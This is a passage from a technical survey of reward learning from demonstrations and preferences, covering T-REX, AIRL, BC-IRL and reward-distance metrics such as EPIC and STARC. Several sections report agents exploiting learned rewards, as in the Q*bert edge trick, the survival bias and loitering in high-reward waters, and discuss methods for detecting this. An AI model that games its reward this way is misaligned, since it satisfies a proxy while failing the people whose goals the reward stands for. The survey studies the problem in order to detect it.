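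The table compares the agent with the best demonstration and with two other methods, GAIL and BCO. BCO is a form of behavioural cloning that does not need a record of the actions. T-REX's figures are for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.28 |
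| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while BCO did worse than the average demonstration in all eight. T-REX also had more information than BCO, because its demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. When the demonstrations came from human novices, again ranked by score, T-REX beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 551 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360, and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600.

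Brown and colleagues also tested the reward directly by comparing its totals with the true scores of games played much better than any demonstration. The two agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. Yet T-REX beat its demonstrations by the most in Q*bert. The agent had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy into jumping off the edge of the board, that appeared in no demonstration, so its enormous score doesn't show that the reward was right.

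T-REX's agent may also have benefited from an incentive to survive. The researchers passed the inferred reward through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so the agent earned some reward for every extra step. The same bias favoured hovering in Lunar Lander. In many Atari games, staying alive also brings points, so the bias would raise the score.

The Pong results fit this explanation, since the reward favoured long games without a clear winner. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to weak demonstrations, and both causes could have contributed.

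A test with human rankings gives another reason for doubt. Online workers compared videos of the same demonstrations, and in Beam Rider their ranking was right for only 63% of the pairs with a clear majority, where guessing would average 50%. Even so, the agent scored 3,457, slightly more than with the correct ranking. In Q*bert, with 76% of pairs ranked correctly, it scored 66,082, about twice its score with the correct ranking. Perhaps the workers were wrong mainly about demonstrations of similar quality, which would do little harm. Otherwise, much of the improvement in these two games must have come from something other than the ranking. In Enduro, the workers ranked 59% of pairs correctly and the agent scored almost nothing, so the ranking clearly mattered there.

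Even a reward that reflects the game may differ from the true one. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall and scores when a brick breaks. T-REX gave its highest reward to a screen with many bricks missing and its lowest to one with an untouched wall. If the reward depends on the number of missing bricks, the agent rightly earns more by breaking them quickly. But clearing the whole wall brings up a new one, so this reward would favour leaving the last brick unbroken. The full wall is worth 432 points and T-REX's agent averaged 221, so its average score is unlikely to reveal this problem.

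### When an agent exploits the reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent using demonstrations and human comparisons between clips of its play. The agent beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games and outperformed humans in two. They also report cases in which the agent exploited, or "hacked", the learned reward by collecting a lot of it without doing what people wanted.

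An error in the reward does more harm once the reward is frozen. If people keep comparing new clips during training, they can rank clips that show an exploit lower soon after it appears. With a frozen reward, longer training gives the agent more chances to find an exploit, and the agent can keep using it.

The Pong scores suggest how much the extra comparisons might help. Brown and colleagues report that the method of Ibarz and colleagues scored 19 after learning from demonstrations that scored at most 0, while T-REX scored −2 after learning from demonstrations that scored at most −6. But T-REX used at most 66 comparisons and the method of Ibarz and colleagues used 3,400, so part of the difference may come from the number of comparisons rather than their timing.

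A researcher can also look for exploits by checking whether several plausible rewards agree about a policy. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX for this purpose. Like T-REX, it learns from ranked games, but it infers a posterior over rewards. It first trains a network to summarise each screen in a few features, then keeps the network fixed, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top\phi(s)$. Testing a new set of weights then requires only the feature totals of the ranked games, with no planning or further play. A laptop can draw 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes.

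Suppose one policy gets a return of 10 under every sampled reward, while another gets 30 under half of them and −8 under the other half. The second has the higher average, 11 against 10. But the return that each policy will achieve or exceed with 95% probability is 10 for the first and −8 for the second. A high average with a low bound suggests that the policy may be exploiting something whose reward the ranking did not determine.

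Bayesian REX played Atari about as well as methods that learn a single reward, or better, and its inventors report evidence that such bounds help detect exploitation. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), which tested an earlier version on five games, had suggested this only as a possibility. The bounds can't reveal an error that all the sampled rewards share. If the features don't record whether a shot hits its target, no choice of weights can penalise an agent for missing, and the sampled rewards may all overrate a poor policy.

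### Cues that accompany good play

Imitation can go wrong when the learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's choice without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a basic problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, report that a policy with this problem typically predicts the expert's recorded actions well but performs badly when it has to act.

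Atari's stacked frames provide one such cue, because several images in a row can reveal what the player has just done, and players often keep doing the same thing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies apprentices that learn to repeat the previous action. If an expert holds each action for 20 decisions on average, a rule that always repeats the expert's last action will agree with the expert about 95% of the time. But a Pong player who starts by standing still and repeats their own last action will never move the paddle.

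Playing the game exposes this mistake at once, so return is a better test here than agreement. A misleading cue in a reward is harder to detect, because an agent can score well as long as the cue and the goal coincide. The remedies in these papers also concern policies. The 2019 study tested its remedy on simplified tasks with a misleading cue added. Pfrommer and colleagues used two simple control tasks, varying the starting state to find which features to hide from behavioural cloning.

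To find out which parts of the screen affected T-REX's learned reward, Brown and colleagues covered 3-by-3-pixel squares one at a time and measured how much the reward changed. In Pong, the reward depended mainly on the ball. In Space Invaders, on the highest-rated screen, it depended on the barriers that protect the player's ship, but not on the ship's position. They concluded that the networks had learned relevant features.

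In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied similar methods to learned rewards and found that the rewards often depended on incidental facts about the environment. They also found that the methods often highlighted changes in the reward that didn't matter.

Potential shaping can change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. Suppose the true reward in Pong is +1 for winning a point and −1 for losing one. A shaped version could also reward every movement of the ball towards the opponent's side and penalise every movement back. Covering the ball would then change the reward on almost every screen. A map that highlights the ball therefore can't show whether the network has learned the aim of the game or only which positions tend to come before a point.

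Altering a game can separate a cue from the goal. In Pong, the opponent's paddle usually follows the ball, so an agent could use the paddle to predict where the ball will go. If a researcher makes the opponent stand still, an agent that relies on this cue will start to miss. *HackAtari* (2024) provides altered Atari games, but they are designed for reinforcement learning, where the agent receives the game's own reward, so a failure in an altered game is due to the agent's policy and not to a wrongly inferred reward.

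An apprentice trained with IRL could fail for the same reason even if its inferred reward were correct, because it learned to act in the original game. To test the reward itself, a researcher would have to train a new agent on it in the altered game.

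## Training a new agent on the inferred reward

Adversarial imitation trains the apprentice and the reward together, and the reward changes whenever the apprentice improves. Each version of the reward, like each set of weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, only has to correct the apprentice's remaining errors. The apprentice can therefore learn to act like the expert even if the final reward is useless for training a new agent from scratch.

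### Why the classifier's reward can vanish

The reward comes from the discriminator, which classifies each move as the expert's with probability $D$. Suppose a particular action in a particular state makes up a share $p$ of the expert's moves and a share $q$ of the apprentice's. If the classifier sees equal numbers of moves from both, training it maximises

$$p\log D+q\log(1-D)$$

for that move. The slope, $p/D-q/(1-D)$, is zero when $D=p/(p+q)$. If braking at a merge makes up 3% of the expert's moves and 1% of the apprentice's, then $D=0.75$, and the common reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 1.39. This is a high reward, so the apprentice learns to brake there more often. Once it brakes as often as the expert, $D=0.5$ and the reward falls to 0.69.

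A perfect apprentice matches the expert on every move, so every move it makes earns the same reward, 0.69. If the researcher freezes the reward at that point, a new agent can't learn from it which of these moves matter. For moves that neither the expert nor the apprentice makes, $p$ and $q$ are both zero, so $D$ is undefined. The classifier's output for those moves depends on what it retains from earlier training.

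### The retraining test and the transfer test

A retraining test scores the final reward separately from the apprentice:

1. Infer a reward from the demonstrations and freeze it.
2. Discard the apprentice and create a new, untrained agent.
3. Train the new agent on the frozen reward alone.
4. Score it by the true reward, or by whether it completes the task.
5. For comparison, train another agent in the same way on the true reward.

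A transfer test follows the same steps, but the researcher changes the environment before training the new agent.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Start | The agent begins on the other side of its target |
| Layout | A gap in a wall moves from left to right |
| Dynamics | The floor becomes more slippery |
| Body | A robot loses the use of two legs |

The true reward must stay the same, because otherwise a failure wouldn't show that the inference was wrong. A target can move, as long as the aim is always to reach it and the reward network receives its position. The discount factor should stay the same too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if potential shaping leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to work with a different discount factor.

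Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, ran both tests on a simple task where a point has five steps to reach the centre of a plane. They included guided cost learning (GCL), an older maximum-entropy method. The GCL apprentice finished exactly on the goal, but a new agent trained on the frozen GCL reward, from the same starting positions, finished at a squared distance of 2.07 from it. A new agent can therefore fail to learn the task from an inferred reward even when that reward doesn't come from an ordinary classifier.

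A new agent can also do better than the apprentice that learned alongside the reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, then trained new agents on the frozen rewards and tested them on held-out voyages. New agents trained on the reward from PEMIRL, a method that infers separate preferences for each vessel, reached 59.2% of destinations, while the apprentice that had learned alongside that reward reached only 4.2%. New agents trained on GAIL's classifier reached 61.7%, compared with 8.9% for random movement.

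These results don't contradict the derivation, which assumes a perfect apprentice. A classifier can still distinguish a poor apprentice from the expert, so the classifier's output may remain informative. This could explain the PEMIRL result, and perhaps GAIL's. Reaching the destination is also an easy test, since an agent could pass it with a reward that ignores everything a captain cares about on the way.

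### AIRL in a new maze and on a damaged robot

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to leave behind a usable reward. Their discriminator has a fixed form,

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the apprentice's own probability of taking the action, which the method knows, and only $f$ is learned. With a perfect apprentice, $D$ is still 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires $e^f$ to equal the expert's probability $\pi_E(a\mid s)$. If the expert in the corridor goes right 85% of the time in cell 2, then $f$ is log 0.85 = −0.16 for going right and log 0.15 = −1.90 for going left.

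This reward isn't uniform, but it only favours what the expert did in the original environment. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The part with $h$ has the form of potential shaping. The researcher discards it after training and keeps $g$, which depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the value of the state plus a constant. As in Lunar Lander, the constant in $g$ can still change what the agent learns if the agent can influence when the episode ends.

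In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while a version that let the reward depend on the action learned a shaped reward. Fu and colleagues then ran two transfer tests. In the first, a point had learned to go around the left side of a wall, and they moved the wall so that the point had to go right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" had learned to run, and they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table gives the average true return over five runs.

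| What the researchers transferred | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, depending on the action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. With the action-dependent reward, the new agent took the old route, which the wall now blocked. The ant's return was only 41% of what the same training achieved with the true reward, but it moved forward by turning to face that way and crawling on its hind legs. The new agent wasn't copying the old gait, since the best policy for the intact ant was to run sideways.

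The comparison with GAIL is less fair than the one between the two AIRL rewards, because GAIL's policy was not trained in the new environment, while both AIRL rewards were used to train new agents there. GAIL's results do show that an ordinary imitation test is a poor guide to transfer. On the intact ant, GAIL scored 1,359 and the action-dependent version of AIRL scored 1,239, and neither score indicated how badly they would do after the injury.

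Making the reward depend only on the state can also make imitation worse. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892 and the action-dependent version scored 1,840. A state-only reward can't directly penalise the effort an action takes, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes an entropy-seeking expert, a true reward that depends only on the state, and training that reaches its ideal end point. The result for $g$ and $h$ also assumes deterministic transitions. Chains of one-step links must also connect all the states, as they do in the corridor. Fu and colleagues call this the decomposability condition.

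That condition is too weak when transitions are random. If an agent lands in a random state whatever it does, every pair of states is linked and the condition holds, but we can't infer anything about the agent's reward from its choices.

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also argues that the reward can satisfy this condition and still fail to transfer. It proposes replacing the condition with $\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states. Under the new condition, a function of the state must be constant if its expected value after a step equals its current value in every state. The paper considers the new condition easy to satisfy in practice. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the rank of the transition matrix to study transfer, for discount factors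 close to 1.

However, the agent that lands at random also meets the rank condition as stated. A condition on where the agent goes can't be enough by itself, because the expert's preferences show only if its actions affect where it goes.

In the slippery corridor, the reward depended on whether the agent slipped. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for many models of the expert, the ambiguity in that example rules out any guarantee that the inferred reward will transfer to new transitions. AIRL avoids the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, so its guarantee requires that assumption to hold.

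The assumption seems to have helped with the Arctic voyages. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used AIRL in its original form and kept only $g$, new agents reached 80.9% of destinations, compared with 59.1% for a version that used $f$ without splitting it. Another implementation predicted the captains' moves better than either, but new agents trained on its reward reached only 35% of destinations on average, with large differences between runs. Held-out likelihood was therefore a poor guide to which reward would transfer.

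When new agents trained on a simpler reward, a weighted sum of features, the share of destinations they reached peaked at 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as they learned to loiter in high-reward waters. Agents in Atari exploited frozen rewards in much the same way. Routes planned directly from the weighted-sum reward followed the real shipping corridors more closely than those from AIRL, but they didn't stop at the destination.

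### New starts and new goals

Szot and colleagues attribute many transfer failures to rewards that are high along the demonstrated paths and low everywhere else. In their point task, the four demonstrations approached the centre from different directions, and AIRL learned an X-shaped reward. An agent that starts between the arms of the X gets a low reward wherever it first moves, so it has little to guide it.

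BC-IRL tests the reward by what an agent learns from it. It trains a policy for one step on the current reward and measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. It then calculates how a small change in the reward would have altered that training step, and adjusts the reward to bring the policy's actions closer to the expert's. Because the policy explores while it learns, the reward also has to be useful away from the demonstrations. In the point task, BC-IRL learned a reward that increased towards the centre from every direction.

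The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode. The new starting positions didn't overlap with the old ones.

| Agent | BC-IRL | AIRL | GCL | f-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original apprentice | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| New agent, same starts | 0.03 | 0.08 | 2.07 | 0.08 |
| New agent, new starts | 0.04 | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.04 |

f-IRL, another maximum-entropy method, passed the retraining test but failed the transfer test. These averages come from only three runs, and AIRL's result from new starts has a standard error of 0.78, so some of its agents may have done well and others very badly.

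Szot and colleagues also used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. In the 100 demonstrations, the targets lay in a cube with 0.2-metre sides. In the hardest test, the sides were 0.55 metres, so only about 5% of targets fell inside the original cube. New agents trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for those trained on AIRL's reward. AIRL's original apprentice, without retraining, succeeded 38% of the time, and behavioural cloning 35%.

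In this test, AIRL's reward was no more useful than its apprentice. It was much more useful with a 0.4-metre cube, where new agents trained on it succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 57% for the original apprentice. A single transfer test can therefore make the same reward look excellent or worthless, depending on how much the researcher changes the environment.

### Good imitation and a useful reward

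Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, measured imitation and the reward separately. Their method, H-AIRL, adds a behavioural cloning term to AIRL and random noise to the apprentice's actions before they reach the classifier. The noise gives the classifier bad moves to learn from even when the apprentice is already good. They tested the method on six control tasks, including Lunar Lander, and on a two-player form of poker.

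In the tasks with discrete actions, H-AIRL's apprentice chose the expert's action more often during training than AIRL's did. New agents trained on H-AIRL's final rewards did at least as well as those trained on AIRL's in every task. However, the weight on behavioural cloning that gives the best apprentice may not give the best reward for a new agent. When the apprentice was trained by behavioural cloning alone, the classifier couldn't learn a useful reward.

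In Mountain Car, the car is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it must rock back and forth to build up speed. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right, and new agents trained on it never learned to rock. H-AIRL's reward favoured different actions at different positions and speeds, and agents trained on it reached the top.

H-AIRL has an advantage in some of these comparisons because it can also fit its reward directly to the true reward of the demonstrated moves. In Mountain Car, a moderate amount of this fitting improved the results. The researchers didn't use it in poker. There, they learned from records of human players, then tested their agents against an agent trained on the money won or lost. The agent trained on H-AIRL's reward won 96 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, and the one trained on AIRL's reward lost 693. With the usual forced bets, a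 player who folded every hand would lose about 750.

The poker result shows that H-AIRL's reward is useful for learning the game, but not that it captures what the players wanted. Players don't reveal the cards they fold, so the records contained no usable examples of folding, one of the most important decisions in poker. Silue and colleagues didn't change the environment in any of these tests, and they acknowledge that theory doesn't guarantee their reward will transfer.

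### Is the reward or the training at fault?

A new agent can fail even if the reward is right, because reinforcement learning may not find the policy that maximises it. This happened in the point task. The researchers had trained new agents for 5 million steps. When an agent trained on AIRL's reward from new starting points for 15 million steps, it finished at a squared distance of 0.08 from the goal, as close as agents got from the original starting points. The reward's highest point was already near the goal, but agents needed more training to find it. Much of BC-IRL's advantage in this task was therefore that its reward was easier to learn from.

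The usual control is to train the same kind of agent, for the same time, on the true reward. *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, part of the documentation for the imitation software library, describes a debugging option that trains the apprentice on the environment's own reward. In the altered maze, the control scored −8.45, so the training method could solve the task. The score of −31.2 with the action-dependent reward therefore can't be due to an impossible maze or a generally incompetent agent.

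The control isn't conclusive, because two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from. The true reward may give an untrained agent little guidance, like the landing-only bonus in Lunar Lander. This may be why the poker agent trained on H-AIRL's reward beat the one trained on the actual winnings. In such cases, an inferred reward can produce a better agent than the true reward without being more accurate.

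Another check is to use the inferred reward to score both the new agent and the agent trained on the true reward. Suppose the new agent scores 50 and the other scores 80. The new agent's training failed to find a policy that scores higher on the inferred reward, so training is at least partly responsible for the shortfall. If the scores are reversed but the new agent does worse on the true reward, the inferred reward ranks the two policies wrongly. The disabled ant's true return alone can't show which of these problems explains its shortfall.

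### Demonstrations from several environments

In small environments, researchers can avoid the problem by computing the new agent's policy exactly. They can also collect demonstrations in more than one environment, since a second can rule out rewards that fit the first. But the identifiability theorems behind this idea assume the researcher knows the experts' policies exactly.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example where this assumption matters. The expert prefers the second of two states. In one environment, the agent lands in the first state 75% of the time whatever it does. In another, its actions change the odds only very slightly. A reward with the wrong sign, which penalises the second state, fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly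 in the second. A researcher could reject this reward with unlimited data but might accept it with a limited number of demonstrations, and an agent trained on it would do badly in a third environment where its actions affect the odds more.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that cannot be detected in each. If the environments differ enough and the inferred reward fits both experts closely enough, the policy that is optimal for that reward will have small regret under any transitions. With one environment, they can guarantee this only for small changes to that environment.

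Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose the environments. In its first phase, their method asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn. It then estimates where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and asks for the next demonstration there. They prove that after the first phase, the regret in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, some error may remain however many demonstrations are given, because it concerns parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

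The test used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from one environment or from a set of ten. In some sets, the ten environments differed from each other by similar amounts, and in others by very different amounts. The table shows the worst regret over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Environments demonstrated | Similar differences | Varied differences |
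|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active choice from the start | Up to ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | Ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With demonstrations from one environment, inferring a reward gave worse results than copying the expert's actions. This is strong evidence against assuming that a reward will transfer better than a policy just because it is a reward. GAIL did worst, which fits the argument about its classifier, although the results don't isolate the cause.

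IRL from several environments did much better than cloning from one when the differences between environments were similar. When the differences varied, cycling through the environments barely beat cloning, and this was where actively choosing environments helped most. The version in the table skips the first phase, so the proof doesn't cover it, but it did slightly better than the version the proof covers.

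Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 mazes with three goals of different value. When they chose mazes actively from the start, they needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case regret that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated, entropy-seeking expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was worth more than any other. A human expert might stand still or give up instead, and the method would then draw the wrong conclusion.

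## Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A retraining test is slow, and when the new agent fails, the researcher may not know whether the reward or the training is at fault. If she knows the true reward, she can compare it with the inferred one without training an agent, although simply subtracting one from the other won't work.

The corridor's true reward and its shaped version rank all policies from a given start in the same order, but they differ on four of the six moves. If we treat each reward as a list of six numbers, the straight-line distance between them is 10.4. The zero reward, which gives an agent nothing to learn from, is closer to the true one, at a distance of 10. This distance can also be small between opposite rewards. Rewards of +0.1 and −0.1 for entering the exit are only 0.2 apart, but the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

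### Removing the shaping first

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores shaping and scale. They called it Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), and it takes three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form that is the same however the reward has been shaped:
$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$
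The states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are random, and the researcher chooses how often each one comes up.
2. Choose a set of transitions, with a weight for each. This is the coverage distribution. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over these transitions.
3. Turn the correlation into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Correlations of 1, 0 and −1 give distances of 0, 0.71 and 1.

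The first step works because shaping subtracts the same potential, $\Phi(s)$, from every transition out of state $s$. Subtracting the average reward for leaving $s$ cancels that potential, and adding the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ cancels the other half of the shaping term.

Suppose the four cells in the corridor have equal weight and the true reward gives 10 for any jump into the exit, even from cell 1. For the move from cell 3 to the exit, the standard form of the true reward is 10 + 0 − 2.5 − 1.69 = 5.81. The shaped reward gives 0 instead of 10 for this move, but its averages also differ, so its standard form is 0 + 5.49 + 1.40 − 1.08 = 5.81. Both standard forms give −1.94 for each of the other five moves, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Without the first step, the correlation over the same six moves would be 0.41.

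Correlating episode returns, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari, is a simpler alternative. It works with shaped rewards if every episode has the same start and end. If the start varies, shaping adds a different amount to each episode's return. Gleave and colleagues tested this on a point that moves along a line towards a target. Correlating returns put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, whereas the EPIC distance was below 0.001. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents on the rewards took over four hours.

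### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$. Then

$$J_{R_A}(\pi_A)-J_{R_A}(\pi_B)\le\frac{16K\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the rewards, and $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two policies do. If a policy makes some transition with probability 1 at some time step, and the coverage distribution gives it a weight of 0.01, then $K$ is at least 100. If the transition has no weight, the guarantee doesn't apply.

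This version of the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, but another covers continuous tasks. The transition probabilities affect the bound only through $K$. Unlike a retraining test, the same distance can therefore bound regret in an environment the researcher has never tried, provided the coverage includes what optimal agents would do there.

However, the guarantee is very loose. Suppose the coverage in the corridor gives equal weight to seven transitions (the six moves and staying in the exit). Then $K$ is 7, and the right-hand side is about 4,200 times the distance. An agent that starts in cell 1 can lose at most 8.1, so the theorem is informative only for distances below 0.002. For larger distances, only experiments can show whether EPIC predicts how well agents will do.

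### The maze test

For their main experiment, Gleave and colleagues used the maze from Fu and colleagues' transfer test, where a point has to get around a wall. They learned one reward by fitting the true reward's values and another from comparisons between short runs. They also ran both versions of AIRL on an expert's demonstrations. Then they measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward with three kinds of coverage, and trained new agents on each learned reward.

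They also designed a reward called Mirage to produce a misleading distance. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | EPIC, random moves | EPIC, expert's moves | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
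| Fitted to true values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, depending on the action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Except for Mirage, rewards close to the true one produced good agents and distant ones produced bad agents. The distances also tracked regret at intermediate stages of reward learning. This test isn't very demanding, because it used only four learned rewards, two clearly good and two clearly bad.

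The AIRL apprentices, which had learned alongside the reward, scored −5.43 and −5.05. Both rewards are poor judged by their EPIC distances and the new agents' returns, though they would look excellent judged by the apprentices' scores alone. State-only AIRL also did much worse here than in Fu and colleagues' tests, where new agents did almost as well as with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five AIRL runs, so one unlucky run can't explain the gap. The two teams used different implementations, which may matter more than either paper suggests.

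Retraining was also misleading. In the altered maze, agents trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored −5.04, while those trained on the true reward scored −6.59, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Judged by return alone, the learned reward would seem more accurate than the true reward it was meant to approximate, when presumably it was just easier to learn from.

A small gridworld shows the opposite problem, in which two different rewards look equivalent. The Path reward favours the middle row, and the Cliff reward does too but adds a penalty of 4 for falling off its edge. When moves are deterministic, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so retraining can't distinguish them. On slippery ground, an agent with the Cliff reward should accept a penalty of 1 and walk along the top row. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

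The EPIC distance was misleading for Mirage. With coverage from random moves, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, and with coverage from the expert's moves, it is indistinguishable from the true reward. Yet agents trained on it scored about −30. The false bonus hardly affects the correlation because the expert never goes near the mirage and random agents rarely do. The mixture, which switches between expert and random moves, gets around the wall and then wanders, and using it for coverage raises the distance to 0.397.

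The distance can also fail to identify a good reward if coverage is too narrow. With random moves confined to a tiny square away from the goal, the reward fitted to true values had a distance of 0.705, and state-only AIRL had 0.713. The advice to choose "broad coverage over plausible transitions" is sensible, but following it requires some idea of where a badly trained agent might go.

### Rewards for impossible moves

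EPIC's standard form averages over all pairs of states, including pairs that no single move connects. In the corridor, it requires a reward for jumping from cell 1 to cell 3. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a learned reward is unreliable for such transitions. A home robot's reward network was never trained on examples of the robot teleporting across a room, so its output for that event is likely arbitrary.

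The effect can be large. Suppose an inferred reward equals the shaped reward on all six possible moves but is 0 for every impossible jump. An agent in the corridor would never encounter the difference. Yet with equal weight on the four cells and on the six moves, the inferred reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.44 instead of 0.

Wulfe and colleagues therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to choose the transitions it averages over:

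$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

In DARD, $S'$ is a state the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The remaining steps are the same as in EPIC. The last term still pairs states that may not be connected. For the move from cell 3 to the exit, it includes a jump from cell 2 to the exit. In the corridor example, DARD reduces the false distance from 0.44 to about 0.32 if it samples the actions independently. In larger environments, the states in the last term are at least close together, and Wulfe and colleagues found that learned rewards were fairly insensitive to such small errors. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained agents significantly better than EPIC did.

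DARD's drawback is that it depends on the model. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions because they may become possible when the environment changes. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and recommend DARD for physical environments whose dynamics are unlikely to change much.

### Bounds in both directions

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, defined a family of distances for a known environment. A STARC metric (short for "standardised reward comparison") also converts each reward to a standard form, then divides that by its size and measures the distance between the results. The standard form has to remove both shaping and changes to the reward that depend on where the agent lands but average to zero, as in the slippery corridor.

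One such standard form is

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ contains the values of the states under any fixed policy, such as acting at random. For a random policy in the corridor, moving right has values of 0.43, 1.38 and 2.64 in cells 1, 2 and 3, and moving left has the same values with a minus sign. These numbers show how much better or worse each move is than acting at random. They are the same for the true reward and the shaped reward. They are also the same for the reward that confused EPIC and DARD, because the formula uses only moves that can happen.

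The main theorems concern any two policies where the second is at least as good under $R_2$. Switching from the first to the second can then lower the return under $R_1$ by at most

$$U\left(\max_\pi J_{R_1}(\pi)-\min_\pi J_{R_1}(\pi)\right)d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment and the chosen metric. There is also a smaller constant, $L$, for which some such pair of policies loses at least the same expression with $L$ in place of $U$. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, including those that aren't optimal.

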